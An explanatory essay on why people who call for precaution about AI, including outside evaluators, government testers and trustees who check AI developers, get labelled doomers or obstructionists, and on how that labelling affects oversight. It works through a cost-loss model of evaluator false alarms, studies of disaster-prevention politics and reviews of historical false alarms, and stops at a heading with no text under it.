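# Why advocates of precaution are called obstructionists, and what that does to the oversight of AI developers

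## The label, the people it is put on, and the overseers of AI developers

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the *No Priors* podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" about artificial intelligence (AI). A doomer is someone who thinks that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe for humanity, and the word is mostly pejorative. According to TechSpot, Huang said that the warnings were science fiction, that they frightened people out of investing in AI, including the investment that would make it safer, and that company heads who asked governments for regulation had "deeply conflicted" intentions. He acknowledged that it would be "too simplistic" to dismiss either the hopeful view or the fearful one entirely.

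"Doomer" is one of several obstructionist labels, which describe a safety-minded person or body as someone whose main effect or aim is to block progress. These labels are applied to forecasters, campaigners who want a halt, and chief executives who want rules. In September 2026, for example, President Trump called people who ask for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The labels are also applied to the small number of people whose job is to check AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable systems. These overseers probably have the most to lose, because their findings count only if companies and officials agree that they should.

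### Three claims in one word

Calling someone an obstructionist usually implies that they are wrong about the risk, that they slow useful work, and that they have hidden motives. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, someone can be right about a danger and still deprive people of a benefit they badly need by delaying a product. A rule can also be necessary even if the person arguing for it stands to profit from it.

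Whether a person is wrong about the risk depends on what AI systems can do, how they behave without supervision, and how good the safeguards are. Huang came back to this claim in July 2026, saying in the interview behind Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) that the idea that AI will end humanity is "complete nonsense" and that policymakers should not restrict the technology over scenarios that have not happened. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than it sounds. A forecaster who gives it a ten per cent chance also expects it not to happen, so a few quiet years barely count against the forecast. But the same reasoning also protects bad forecasts, so a forecaster who wants to be believed has to make smaller predictions that could fail sooner.

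Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, responds in passing to the comparison with science fiction in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He points out that a person in 1920 would have called a 1969 moon landing science fiction too. His example shows only that calling something science fiction doesn't settle whether it will happen, since plenty of science fiction has stayed fiction.

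Testing the claim about slowing useful work requires an estimate of what the developer would otherwise have released, when, and how much good it would have done, less any harm the delay prevented. The leaders of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums), made almost exactly this claim when they described "a vast force" that wants to slow AI deployment and keep American workers from its benefits, according to Fortune (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes safety groups that want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligent AI. It is accurate to say that these groups want to block that work, and they would agree; the dispute is over whether the work is progress. It is much less clear that a tester who examines a model before release and writes up the results blocks anything.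 Huang's version of the claim, that fear drives away the money that makes AI safer, can at least be tested against investment figures.

Judging people's motives requires evidence about who pays them, what they stand to gain, and above all what they do when their stated concern and their interest conflict. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the claim about motives its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", as *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI and Trump-allied technology figures make a more specific charge, that the "doomers" promote regulation that will favour Anthropic. This charge has some basis. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors,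 and a company that asks for rules may hope to comply with them more easily than its rivals can.

But this evidence is about donors and companies. It applies to an evaluator only if someone can trace the interest to that evaluator. The other side can be suspected of self-interest too. Axios notes that Huang's good relations with the administration coincided with permission for Nvidia to resume some chip exports to China. Proving a bad motive on either side would not change the size of the risk.

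So the label is fair when the evidence supports the specific claim about the specific person. A rough way to find out is to ask what result would satisfy them. Someone who names a test that a model could pass, and then accepts a pass, is not an obstructionist in any useful sense, but someone who demands a harder test after every pass may well be. Much of the unfairness comes from using evidence against a campaigner to accuse a tester.

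Overseers can also face a different accusation, capture, which holds that they serve the interests of the companies they are meant to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer of a "real risk" that many in the AI safety movement are "too cozy" with AI companies. An overseer can't answer both accusations with the same approach, because one that fears the capture charge will keep its distance from developers, while one that fears the obstructionist label will be tempted to move closer to show that it can be reasonable.

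The other accusation comes from critics of the industry, who attack talk of doom as a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Critics can make this complaint without believing in AI progress. The evidence for it is thin so far. Häggström cites two preliminary studies. One tracked measures of attention and funding after warnings of extinction filled the news in spring 2023. Work on present-day AI harms seemed to have gained over the rest of that year, though much else changed in the same months. The other study was an experiment in which people gave more support to tackling present-day problems after being introduced to AI safety concerns.

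### Precaution, and how a frame works

The people given this label all advocate precaution, which means acting to limit a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Everyone does this to some degree, as when a driver slows down in fog. The precautionary principle makes it a rule for public policy, but the principle's forms differ so much that people who argue about it often have different versions in mind.

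Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The standard example is the Rio Declaration, in which governments at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The strong form puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public, as in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998. On the strictest reading, the activity cannot go ahead until its proponent shows that it is safe.

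In AI, the weak form is enough to justify letting an outside body test a model before release, but a ban on building superintelligence until somebody proves it can be controlled needs the strong form. Critics who say that precaution would stop everything are attacking the strong form, often with reason, but their criticism does not apply to a request for tests.

Whether an audience hears "test it first" or "stop it" depends a good deal on framing. In the usual definition, which the political scientist Robert Entman gave in 1993, to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement and remedy. A frame can do this through selection alone, without making any false statements.

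Sacks's remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 fit the definition well. According to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), the problem he described was that the United States might lose the AI race, and the cause was a "fit of pessimism" and the prospect of 1,200 different state AI laws. His moral judgement was that the doomer mindset is a "self-inflicted injury", and the remedy that follows is fewer state rules. A safety advocate could take the same facts, including the race, and call the race itself the problem. Sacks's frame leaves almost no role for an overseer, because it presents checking only as a burden.

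### Doomer, decel, Luddite, safetyist

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s it described people in online circles who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and it spread to pessimists about climate, population and other issues. Around 2018 it became an internet meme depicting a bleak young man who has given up, with an echo of the dismissive "boomer". The AI sense became common in the early 2020s. AI researchers and the rationalist community (an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning) already used a related term, "P(doom)", as half-joking shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 made both terms widely known.

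People disagree about whether "doomer" is a slur or a needed name. One instructive argument took place on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, where many of the people the word describes write. The user who began it thought the word made everybody think worse, because it turns a belief that someone holds on present evidence, and might drop next month, into a tribal identity. The user also objected that outsiders apply the word, often in mockery, and that nobody agrees on what it means. The user had assumed it covered people who put the chance of doom above 80 per cent, but heard several other definitions after asking around at a party. The user preferred "AI pessimist", or just stating the probability.

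The replies were not all sympathetic. One commenter said that people need a name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme. The commenter rejected "AI safety" because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known pessimist, had disowned that term in favour of "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. The commenter preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one. Others noted that "AI pessimist" would also cover scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are as scathing about talk of doom as they are about AI. Someone reported hearing "doomer" used without insult in Berkeley offices full of safety researchers. Another participant countered that the whole purpose of such a word is to reduce an argument to something people can ignore.

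Both camps seem to be right about different speakers. The label refers to a real cluster of views that needs a name, but it conflates how likely a person thinks catastrophe is with what the person wants done about it. An evaluator may hold a high estimate of the risk and ask only to examine the model.

"Decel", short for decelerationist, comes from effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The people it is applied to generally reject it. Häggström, who opposes accelerationism, gives a fair account of the reasoning behind the label: accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen think the greatest AI-related threat to human flourishing is that excessive safety concerns and overregulation will slow or halt progress toward it. If they are right, obstruction would be catastrophic, and the label would warn of a real danger.

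"Luddite" comes from the English textile workers who smashed machinery from 1811. Some present-day critics of technology companies proudly call themselves Luddites, but AI safety researchers have mostly dreaded the label. Häggström recalls that talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among them, for fear of sounding Luddite, until the taboo eased around 2022. If this one insider's recollection is accurate, fear of a label kept the people most worried about the risk from discussing a policy option. "Safetyist" resembles "safetyism", a term of abuse for putting safety above every other value, but Häggström uses "AI safetyist" neutrally, for his own side.

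### Who checks an AI developer

An independent overseer is a person or body that checks an AI developer and does not answer to its management. Independent overseers include outside evaluators, government testers, and independent directors or trustees. The developer's own safety staff are not independent, but the overseers rely heavily on what these employees report.

| | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they can compel |
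|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR | Their own boards; the developer decides whether to let them in | Donors, or the developer as a client | Nothing; they can decline the work, or publish what their agreement allows |
| Government testers | The government of the day | Taxpayers | In the United States, nothing; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Independent directors and trustees | Shareholders, a parent foundation or a trust | Usually the company | Company records and, with enough votes, the removal of the chief executive |
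| Safety staff | Management | The developer | Nothing; they can object, refuse, resign or speak out |

The right-hand column shows that, except for company boards, American overseers of AI depend almost entirely on developers' consent. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and fine a developer that refuses.

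The Commerce Department division that tests AI systems for the American government shows that an overseer can have an official title but little money or stable leadership. The division, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre lost one director within days of hiring in April 2026 and the next within months, and it has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings will now be softened to suit the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre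 more support, which complicates the view that developers resist oversight.

Evaluators also face a trade-off between closeness to a developer and distance from it. An embedded evaluator's staff have continuing, employee-like access inside the developer, so they see far more than a visitor with a few days and a test account, but they also depend far more on the developer's goodwill. By November 2026 OpenAI had "somewhat embedded evaluators", according to *AI #195*, an instalment of a weekly AI newsletter (Zvi, 2026).

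Directors hold the strongest powers. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the OpenAI company, and a safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. In 2023, Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Even so, part-time directors and trustees know mostly what management and safety staff tell them.

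### From label to oversight

Overseers who cannot compel have to persuade, so they depend mainly on legitimacy, which is acceptance by companies, officials and the public that an overseer is entitled to check and that its findings should count. The sociologist Mark Suchman divided legitimacy into three kinds in 1995. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a developer accepts an evaluator because a clean report reassures customers. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the overseer does the right thing in the right way. Cognitive legitimacy, the deepest kind, exists when people take an arrangement so much for granted that its absence would seem strange. Government crash tests for cars have cognitive legitimacy, at least in the United States, but AI evaluation does not yet.

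An obstructionist label could damage each kind of legitimacy in a different way. The claim that overseers slow useful work makes cooperating with them less attractive, which weakens their pragmatic legitimacy, while the claim about their motives weakens their moral legitimacy. Repetition alone may weaken their cognitive legitimacy, since people can hardly take overseers' role for granted when they hear it disputed every week.

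If the label weakens oversight, it does so in several steps. People use the label, and some of their audience believes it and comes to see the overseer as less legitimate. That makes it harder to recruit good people, or to get the available ones accepted, and oversight gets worse. Any of these steps could fail. Listeners may already have picked a side and learn nothing from the label, or they may distrust the speaker enough to think better of the target. Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, offers some support for the middle steps. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to lean into or to push back against, but she blamed the money flowing into both camps rather than the vocabulary.

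Her explanation is one of several competing ones. A tester with $10 million and no legal powers would be weak even if nobody had ever been called a doomer. Labels also don't always last. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, about a year later, a new frontier model led officials in the same administration to reconsider that stance.

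## Why preventing harm can look like obstruction: the theory

Evaluators would have some of their reputation for obstruction even if nobody had a reason to insult them, because when someone delays a product and nothing bad happens, onlookers can see the delay but not the harm it may have prevented.

### Twenty flags

Suppose an outside evaluator examines AI models before release and flags some as risky. Releasing a flagged model anyway has a 5 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. Delaying the release to fix the problem causes a loss of 10 units and, we assume for simplicity, removes the risk completely. The expected loss from releasing the model is therefore 50 units, five times the loss from delaying it.

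In general, a delay is worthwhile when p × L > C, where p is the chance of harm, L is the loss and C is the cost of delay. Dividing both sides by L gives p > C/L, so the threshold in this case is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule, and a fruit grower follows it when deciding whether to pay to heat an orchard on a night when frost is possible. If the delay removed only half the risk, the threshold would double to 2 per cent.

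With a threshold this low, a good evaluator will raise many false alarms, which are warnings about harms that would not have occurred. On average, 19 of every 20 flags in the example are false alarms, and the evaluator is right to raise all of them. A developer who judges evaluators by how often their warnings come true will get rid of good ones.

Suppose the developer ignores 20 flags in a row. If each flagged risk has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm and the risks are independent, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, even though all 20 warnings were sound.

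A needless evaluator, by contrast, flags models that carry a risk of only 0.5 per cent. Heeding one of these flags gives up 10 units to save an expected 5, so the obstructionist label fits, because this evaluator slows useful work for too little return. If 20 of these flags are ignored, the chance that no harm follows is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent.

An observer who doesn't know whether an evaluator is competent or needless can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds that the evaluator is needless by the ratio of the evidence's probability with a needless evaluator to its probability with a competent one. Here that ratio is 0.90/0.36, or about 2.5, so someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that the evaluator is needless at about 72 per cent. This is only modest evidence. Reaching 95 per cent would take 64 ignored flags without a single harm, and with a competent evaluator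 the chance of such a run is below 4 per cent.

The observer should still heed the 21st flag. With a 28 per cent chance that the evaluator is competent, the average risk of the next flagged release is 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 0.5, or about 1.8 per cent, which is above the threshold. The average would fall below 1 per cent only after 45 flags had been ignored without harm. So a reasonable person can think that an evaluator is probably unnecessary and still want the developer to heed its flags.

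An observer who starts out giving the evaluator less than a one-in-nine chance of being competent should ignore even the first flag, because the average risk is already below 1 per cent. Calling an evaluator obstructionist could therefore do damage by lowering people's opinion of the evaluator before they have seen any results.

A disaster is much more informative about the evaluator than a quiet run. The chance of at least one harm in 20 ignored flags is 64 per cent with the competent evaluator and under 10 per cent with the needless one. After a harm, an observer who began at even odds would therefore be about 87 per cent confident that the evaluator is competent. Unfortunately, the evaluator is vindicated this way only if the event it was trying to prevent happens.

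If the developer heeds every flag, observers learn nothing from outcomes. A delayed and repaired model causes no harm, whichever kind of evaluator flagged it. The probability of seeing no harm is therefore 1 for both kinds, so the ratio is 1 and the odds never change, however many flags are raised. Meanwhile, everyone can see the cost of the delays, which is 200 units for every 20 flags.

Outsiders can sometimes judge an evaluator's flag by evidence other than outcomes. If the evaluator gets a model to write a working cyberattack in a laboratory, outsiders can examine the attack. This is harder for the largest AI harms, because nobody can safely reproduce them and experts' estimates of their probability differ by more than the factor of ten that separates the competent evaluator from the needless one.

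### Does prevention earn any credit?

Real observers don't do these calculations, so their behaviour has to be studied separately. The best-known evidence that they undervalue prevention comes from American elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness.

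They combined disaster, spending and voting data from the 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used regressions to relate the vote share of the president's party in a county to relief and preparedness spending per person over the three years before the election. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote share, fixed differences between counties and national swings.

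Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

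One possible mechanism in the paper, among several, is that voters can't reward politicians for preventing a flood that voters never saw. However, one of the paper's own results points to a different explanation. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none, even though people can see that their street has been cleared. Voters may have been rewarding the money they received rather than the government's help with the disaster.

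There is also direct evidence that people like prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first. Prevention was the choice of 69 per cent and relief of 20 per cent, and even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a majority chose prevention. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Extra prevention gained these governors 3.3 times as much electoral support as extra relief.

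It is easy to favour prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters passed 82 per cent of the 11 state referendums they found that legislatures had put on the ballot and that dealt only with disaster prevention. The rate for all state referendums put on the ballot by legislatures over a similar period was 75 per cent. Eleven is a small sample, but the results suggest that the public does care about prevention. Gilens and colleagues attribute the gap between attitudes and elections to a lack of information. Disaster relief follows an event that fills the news, while few voters ever hear what an incumbent spent on flood defences.

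An experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, helps to reconcile the two findings. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people to choose between pairs of fictional parliamentary candidates after an imagined flood. The descriptions randomly varied whether each candidate had tried to prepare for the flood or provide relief, and whether the effort had worked. People rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when they learned that preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. People who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed also seemed to become more willing to reward it.

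The evidence suggests that prevention earns little credit when people cannot tell whether it worked, but the claim that it earns no credit at all is too strong. Hartmann could tell respondents that prevention had worked, which an AI evaluator usually cannot do.

Suspicion about motives can make matters worse, even when voters are rational. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention but would still punish one who spent more. Hartmann explains that voters take the spending as a sign of corruption because they know less than politicians about whether a project is needed, and a corrupt politician can profit from building one that isn't. An evaluator could face the same suspicion if its funding or importance grows with the number of dangers it reports. Paying evaluators the same whatever they find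 would reduce this suspicion.

It is also uncertain whether Americans' enthusiasm for prevention extends to AI. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the survey's researchers, suggests that people judge prevention worthwhile from their own experience and from proverbs about an ounce of prevention. People have experienced storms and epidemics, but not an AI catastrophe.

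### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Opponents of a precaution usually go beyond saying that they cannot see its benefits and give a reason why it will fail. The economist Albert Hirschman listed three such reasons in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein revisited them in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022).

The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. One example is Huang's claim that doom talk frightens away the investment that would make AI safer. Opponents of a pause similarly warn that chips would pile up in the meantime, so development would speed up suddenly once the pause ended.

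The futility argument is that the reform will have no noticeable effect. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes industry warnings that the cost of complying with AI rules will drive development to less restrictive places. If that happened, the rules would move the risk without reducing it.

The jeopardy argument is that a reform, even if good in itself, endangers something more valuable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial, objected that pacing AI globally in cooperation with China "would mean ceding the American edge in AI development".

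Amodei uses similar arguments himself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him in November calling a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first and partly because AI has great benefits. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accepts much of the premise but disagrees with the conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore uses the argument that a slowdown by one country would be futile to support a bigger slowdown under an international agreement.

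People who want to slow AI can thus make these arguments in good faith. Hirschman did not think the arguments were always false, but he complained that people repeat them almost mechanically, whatever the case. Sunstein recommends testing them, and warns in particular that measures called futile often turn out to have modest effects. He imagines an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 of the roughly 480,000 deaths from smoking in the United States each year. That is a small share, but if each life is worth $10 million, as he assumes, the benefit is about $10 billion a year. Similarly, an evaluator who catches one serious flaw has not made AI safe, but catching it may still be worth far more than it cost.

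Hirschman also criticized his own side. The same book describes a stock progressive argument that disaster will follow unless society acts at once. Advocates of precaution often use this argument, and it needs testing as much as their opponents' arguments do.

Sunstein adds an argument from distraction, that a modest reform uses up the attention a bigger one needed. Someone who wants a halt to superintelligence could make this argument against evaluators, because their tests might reassure the public enough to prevent a ban. Evaluators would then face a version of the capture charge from people who think they obstruct too little. Sunstein finds the evidence for distraction in other policy areas extraordinarily weak.

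### Why people would want to believe it

Sunstein suggests that people accept these arguments partly because they want them to be true. The two main accounts of why people want this differ on who will call advocates of precaution obstructionists, and when.

The interest account starts from who gains and who loses from delay. In the worked example, a delay costs one developer 10 units and saves the public an expected 50. If a million people share that saving, each gains 0.00005 units, which is too little to lobby for, while the developer has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If the interest account is right, the label should come from those who lose from delay and from people they fund. They should use it most when a rule or a vote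 is near, and aim it at people who can impose a delay rather than at pessimists with no influence.

Some of the record fits this theory. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, written by critics of the industry, reports that AI regulation came under swift attack as needless bureaucracy and friction while the federal government completely reversed its stance. But a change of government could explain the timing even without any lobbying.

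The response to Amodei's call in September is harder for the interest account to explain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, even though their companies would bear the cost of a slowdown. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leader may gain from slowing everyone down. Sacks, quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel, and said that fear of product-liability claims already gave them a selfish reason for caution.

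Any of this may be true, but if money explains both why companies oppose a slowdown and why they support one, we can't use it to predict which position a company will take. For the interest account to be useful, we have to identify each party's interest before looking at what that party says.

System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate, even when those arrangements work against them, because believing otherwise is unsettling. Someone who warns that a celebrated industry might cause a catastrophe threatens that belief, and calling the person a doomer helps restore it. The theory predicts that people with no money at stake will use the label too, including some whom the precaution would protect. They should do so most when they feel that critics are attacking the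 existing order, or when they believe they can't escape that order.

The Free Beacon's editors have no obvious financial stake in a delay, and their editorial appeals to the nation. It compares Amodei with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom President Truman called a "crybaby scientist" after Oppenheimer lamented the atomic bomb. The editors seem more likely to be defending a system than their own finances, although ordinary partisanship would explain the editorial about as well.

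The theory has a weakness when applied to AI, because it is unclear what the "system" is. If it is American capitalism and faith in technology, safety advocates threaten it. If it is a world in which people do most of the work and make the decisions, AI developers threaten it, and the theory predicts hostility towards them instead. Which group faces hostility probably depends on how inevitable people think AI is.

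| Explanation | Who should use the label | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen benefits | Anyone who sees the delay but not the prevented harm | After a long quiet period | No change after a visible near miss |
| Interests | Those who pay for delay, and people they fund | Just before a rule, vote or release decision | Equal use by people with nothing at stake |
| System justification | People with nothing at stake as well | When the existing order seems threatened or inescapable | Use only by people with a stake |

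More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Companies may call advocates of precaution obstructionists because doing so is profitable, and the public may then adopt the label because they find it reassuring.

### When the charge is right

Even if all of this explains why people believe the label, the label may still be true. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known argument that precaution itself can be dangerous. He argued that nobody can foresee most hazards, so societies become safer by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error stops this learning and keeps out new products that would have replaced more dangerous old ones. Wildavsky used the example of a jogger, whose risk of a heart attack rises during a run but falls over a lifetime of running.

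*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes an argument similar to his. It holds that laws written in fear of a new technology suppress experiments and entrench the companies already in the market. It favors the common law's general tools, which judges adapt case by case. Sacks's point about product liability is related, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it even without a regulator.

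The worked example shows where Wildavsky is right. Suppose the developer first releases a flagged model to a tenth of its users, and this cuts the possible loss from 1,000 units to 100. The threshold for delay rises to 10 per cent. A 5 per cent risk is now below it, so the developer should go ahead with the limited release and learn from what happens, and an evaluator who insisted on delay would be obstructing.

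Defenders of precaution reply that trial and error works only when errors are small, visible and reversible. A limited release does not reduce every harm, because a single user is enough to misuse a model that can design a weapon. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, and the worst catastrophes would leave no courts to hear claims. Wildavsky accepted prevention where people understand a danger well and know what to do about it. His argument also gives some support to evaluators, since a laboratory test is a trial in which errors do little harm.

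In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Delay has risks too, as when a regulator holds back a medicine that would have saved lives, so a principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both acting and failing to act. He argued that people think the principle gives guidance because they notice mainly vivid or unfamiliar risks and overlook others.

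In the worked example, this is a dispute about C. If the delayed model would have sped up medical research, C might be 60 units instead of 10. The threshold would then be 6 per cent, and a 5 per cent risk would no longer justify a flag. Someone who counts the harms of releasing a model but ignores what patients lose by waiting deserves to be called an obstructionist.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) contrasts strict precaution with an "innovation principle", whose supporters want development with as little regulation as possible. Taken strictly, that principle is open to the opposite objection, because it leaves out the risks of acting.

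Some defenders of precaution have answered Sunstein by giving up the strong form of the precautionary principle and keeping precaution for catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepts this when the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign it a probability. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz gave another answer in 2002, arguing that analysts look for the side-risks of regulation and overlook its side-benefits. Sacks unintentionally pointed to one such benefit when he said that customers want reliable and predictable models. If so, some of the time a developer spends fixing a flagged model improves the product, and delay does less harm than it seems.

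A further reply is that delay usually postpones a benefit, while a catastrophe may be permanent. This is true for society as a whole, but not for a patient who dies during the delay. The reply therefore works only when the possible loss is much larger than the benefits lost by waiting, so whoever asks for the delay needs to estimate both.

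## What earlier risk disputes show

In arguments about AI, advocates of precaution cite leaded petrol and the space shuttle Challenger, while their opponents cite nuclear power and the year 2000 computer bug. But people remember these cases because of how they ended, so the cases can't show how often warnings turn out to be right.

People whose warnings prove right become famous, and the public forgets most of the others. Suppose experts raise 100 alarms and ten are justified. Historians write about nine of the justified alarms and two of the rest. Someone who reads all 11 accounts will conclude that such warnings are right about 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Critics of regulation create the opposite bias when they compile lists of scares that came to nothing.

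### Counting the false alarms

The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The agency asked contributors to report when the first credible warning came in each case, what the authorities did about it, and what harm or expense resulted from acting or failing to act. A British factory inspector reported the danger of asbestos in 1898, and Britain banned the last type in 1999.

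In every case in the first volume, early warnings existed and the authorities took no preventive action. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received none that they thought suitable. This is weak evidence that such examples are rare, because the editors themselves decided which ones were suitable. The agency also took a side in the argument. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the second volume, it blamed opposition to precaution on "vested interests" and on scientists too attached to conventional ideas.

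The second volume does include a search for false alarms. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction, most of them in a few works by Allan Mazur, Aaron Wildavsky and other writers on health scares. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

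| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No government acted on the warning | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

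Only two of the four false alarms, a warning label on saccharin and a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, resemble what people mean by obstruction. The other two did not involve blocking a technology. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra corn because they expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and stopped after a rare nerve disorder turned up more often among the vaccinated.

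In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that the test was too lenient towards people who warned of risks, because the review labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as causes. Some of the verdicts do look generous. The review counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators class it as generally safe.

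The definition also leaves out false alarms that did harm without government action. No health agency withdrew the MMR vaccine, but frightened British parents refused it and vaccination rates fell. The 88 cases were also a list of accusations rather than a sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution. The review does support the narrower conclusion that lists of famous scares contain many real dangers.

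Mazur, a sociologist, started with a better sample, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had collected by 1977, before the outcome of many of them was clear. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Thirteen false alarms out of 31 is not a bad record compared with that of the good evaluator in the earlier worked example, 19 of whose 20 flags were false alarms. However, the sample is small, and only one man judged the warnings.

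Mazur also found that the source of a warning could have helped people at the time judge whether it was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received didn't indicate whether it was true. Neither Mazur nor Hansen and Tickner tabulated what opponents called the people who gave the warnings, so their figures can't show whether people who are right are called obstructionists more often than people who are wrong. The only evidence on that comes from individual cases.

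### Four warnings that proved right

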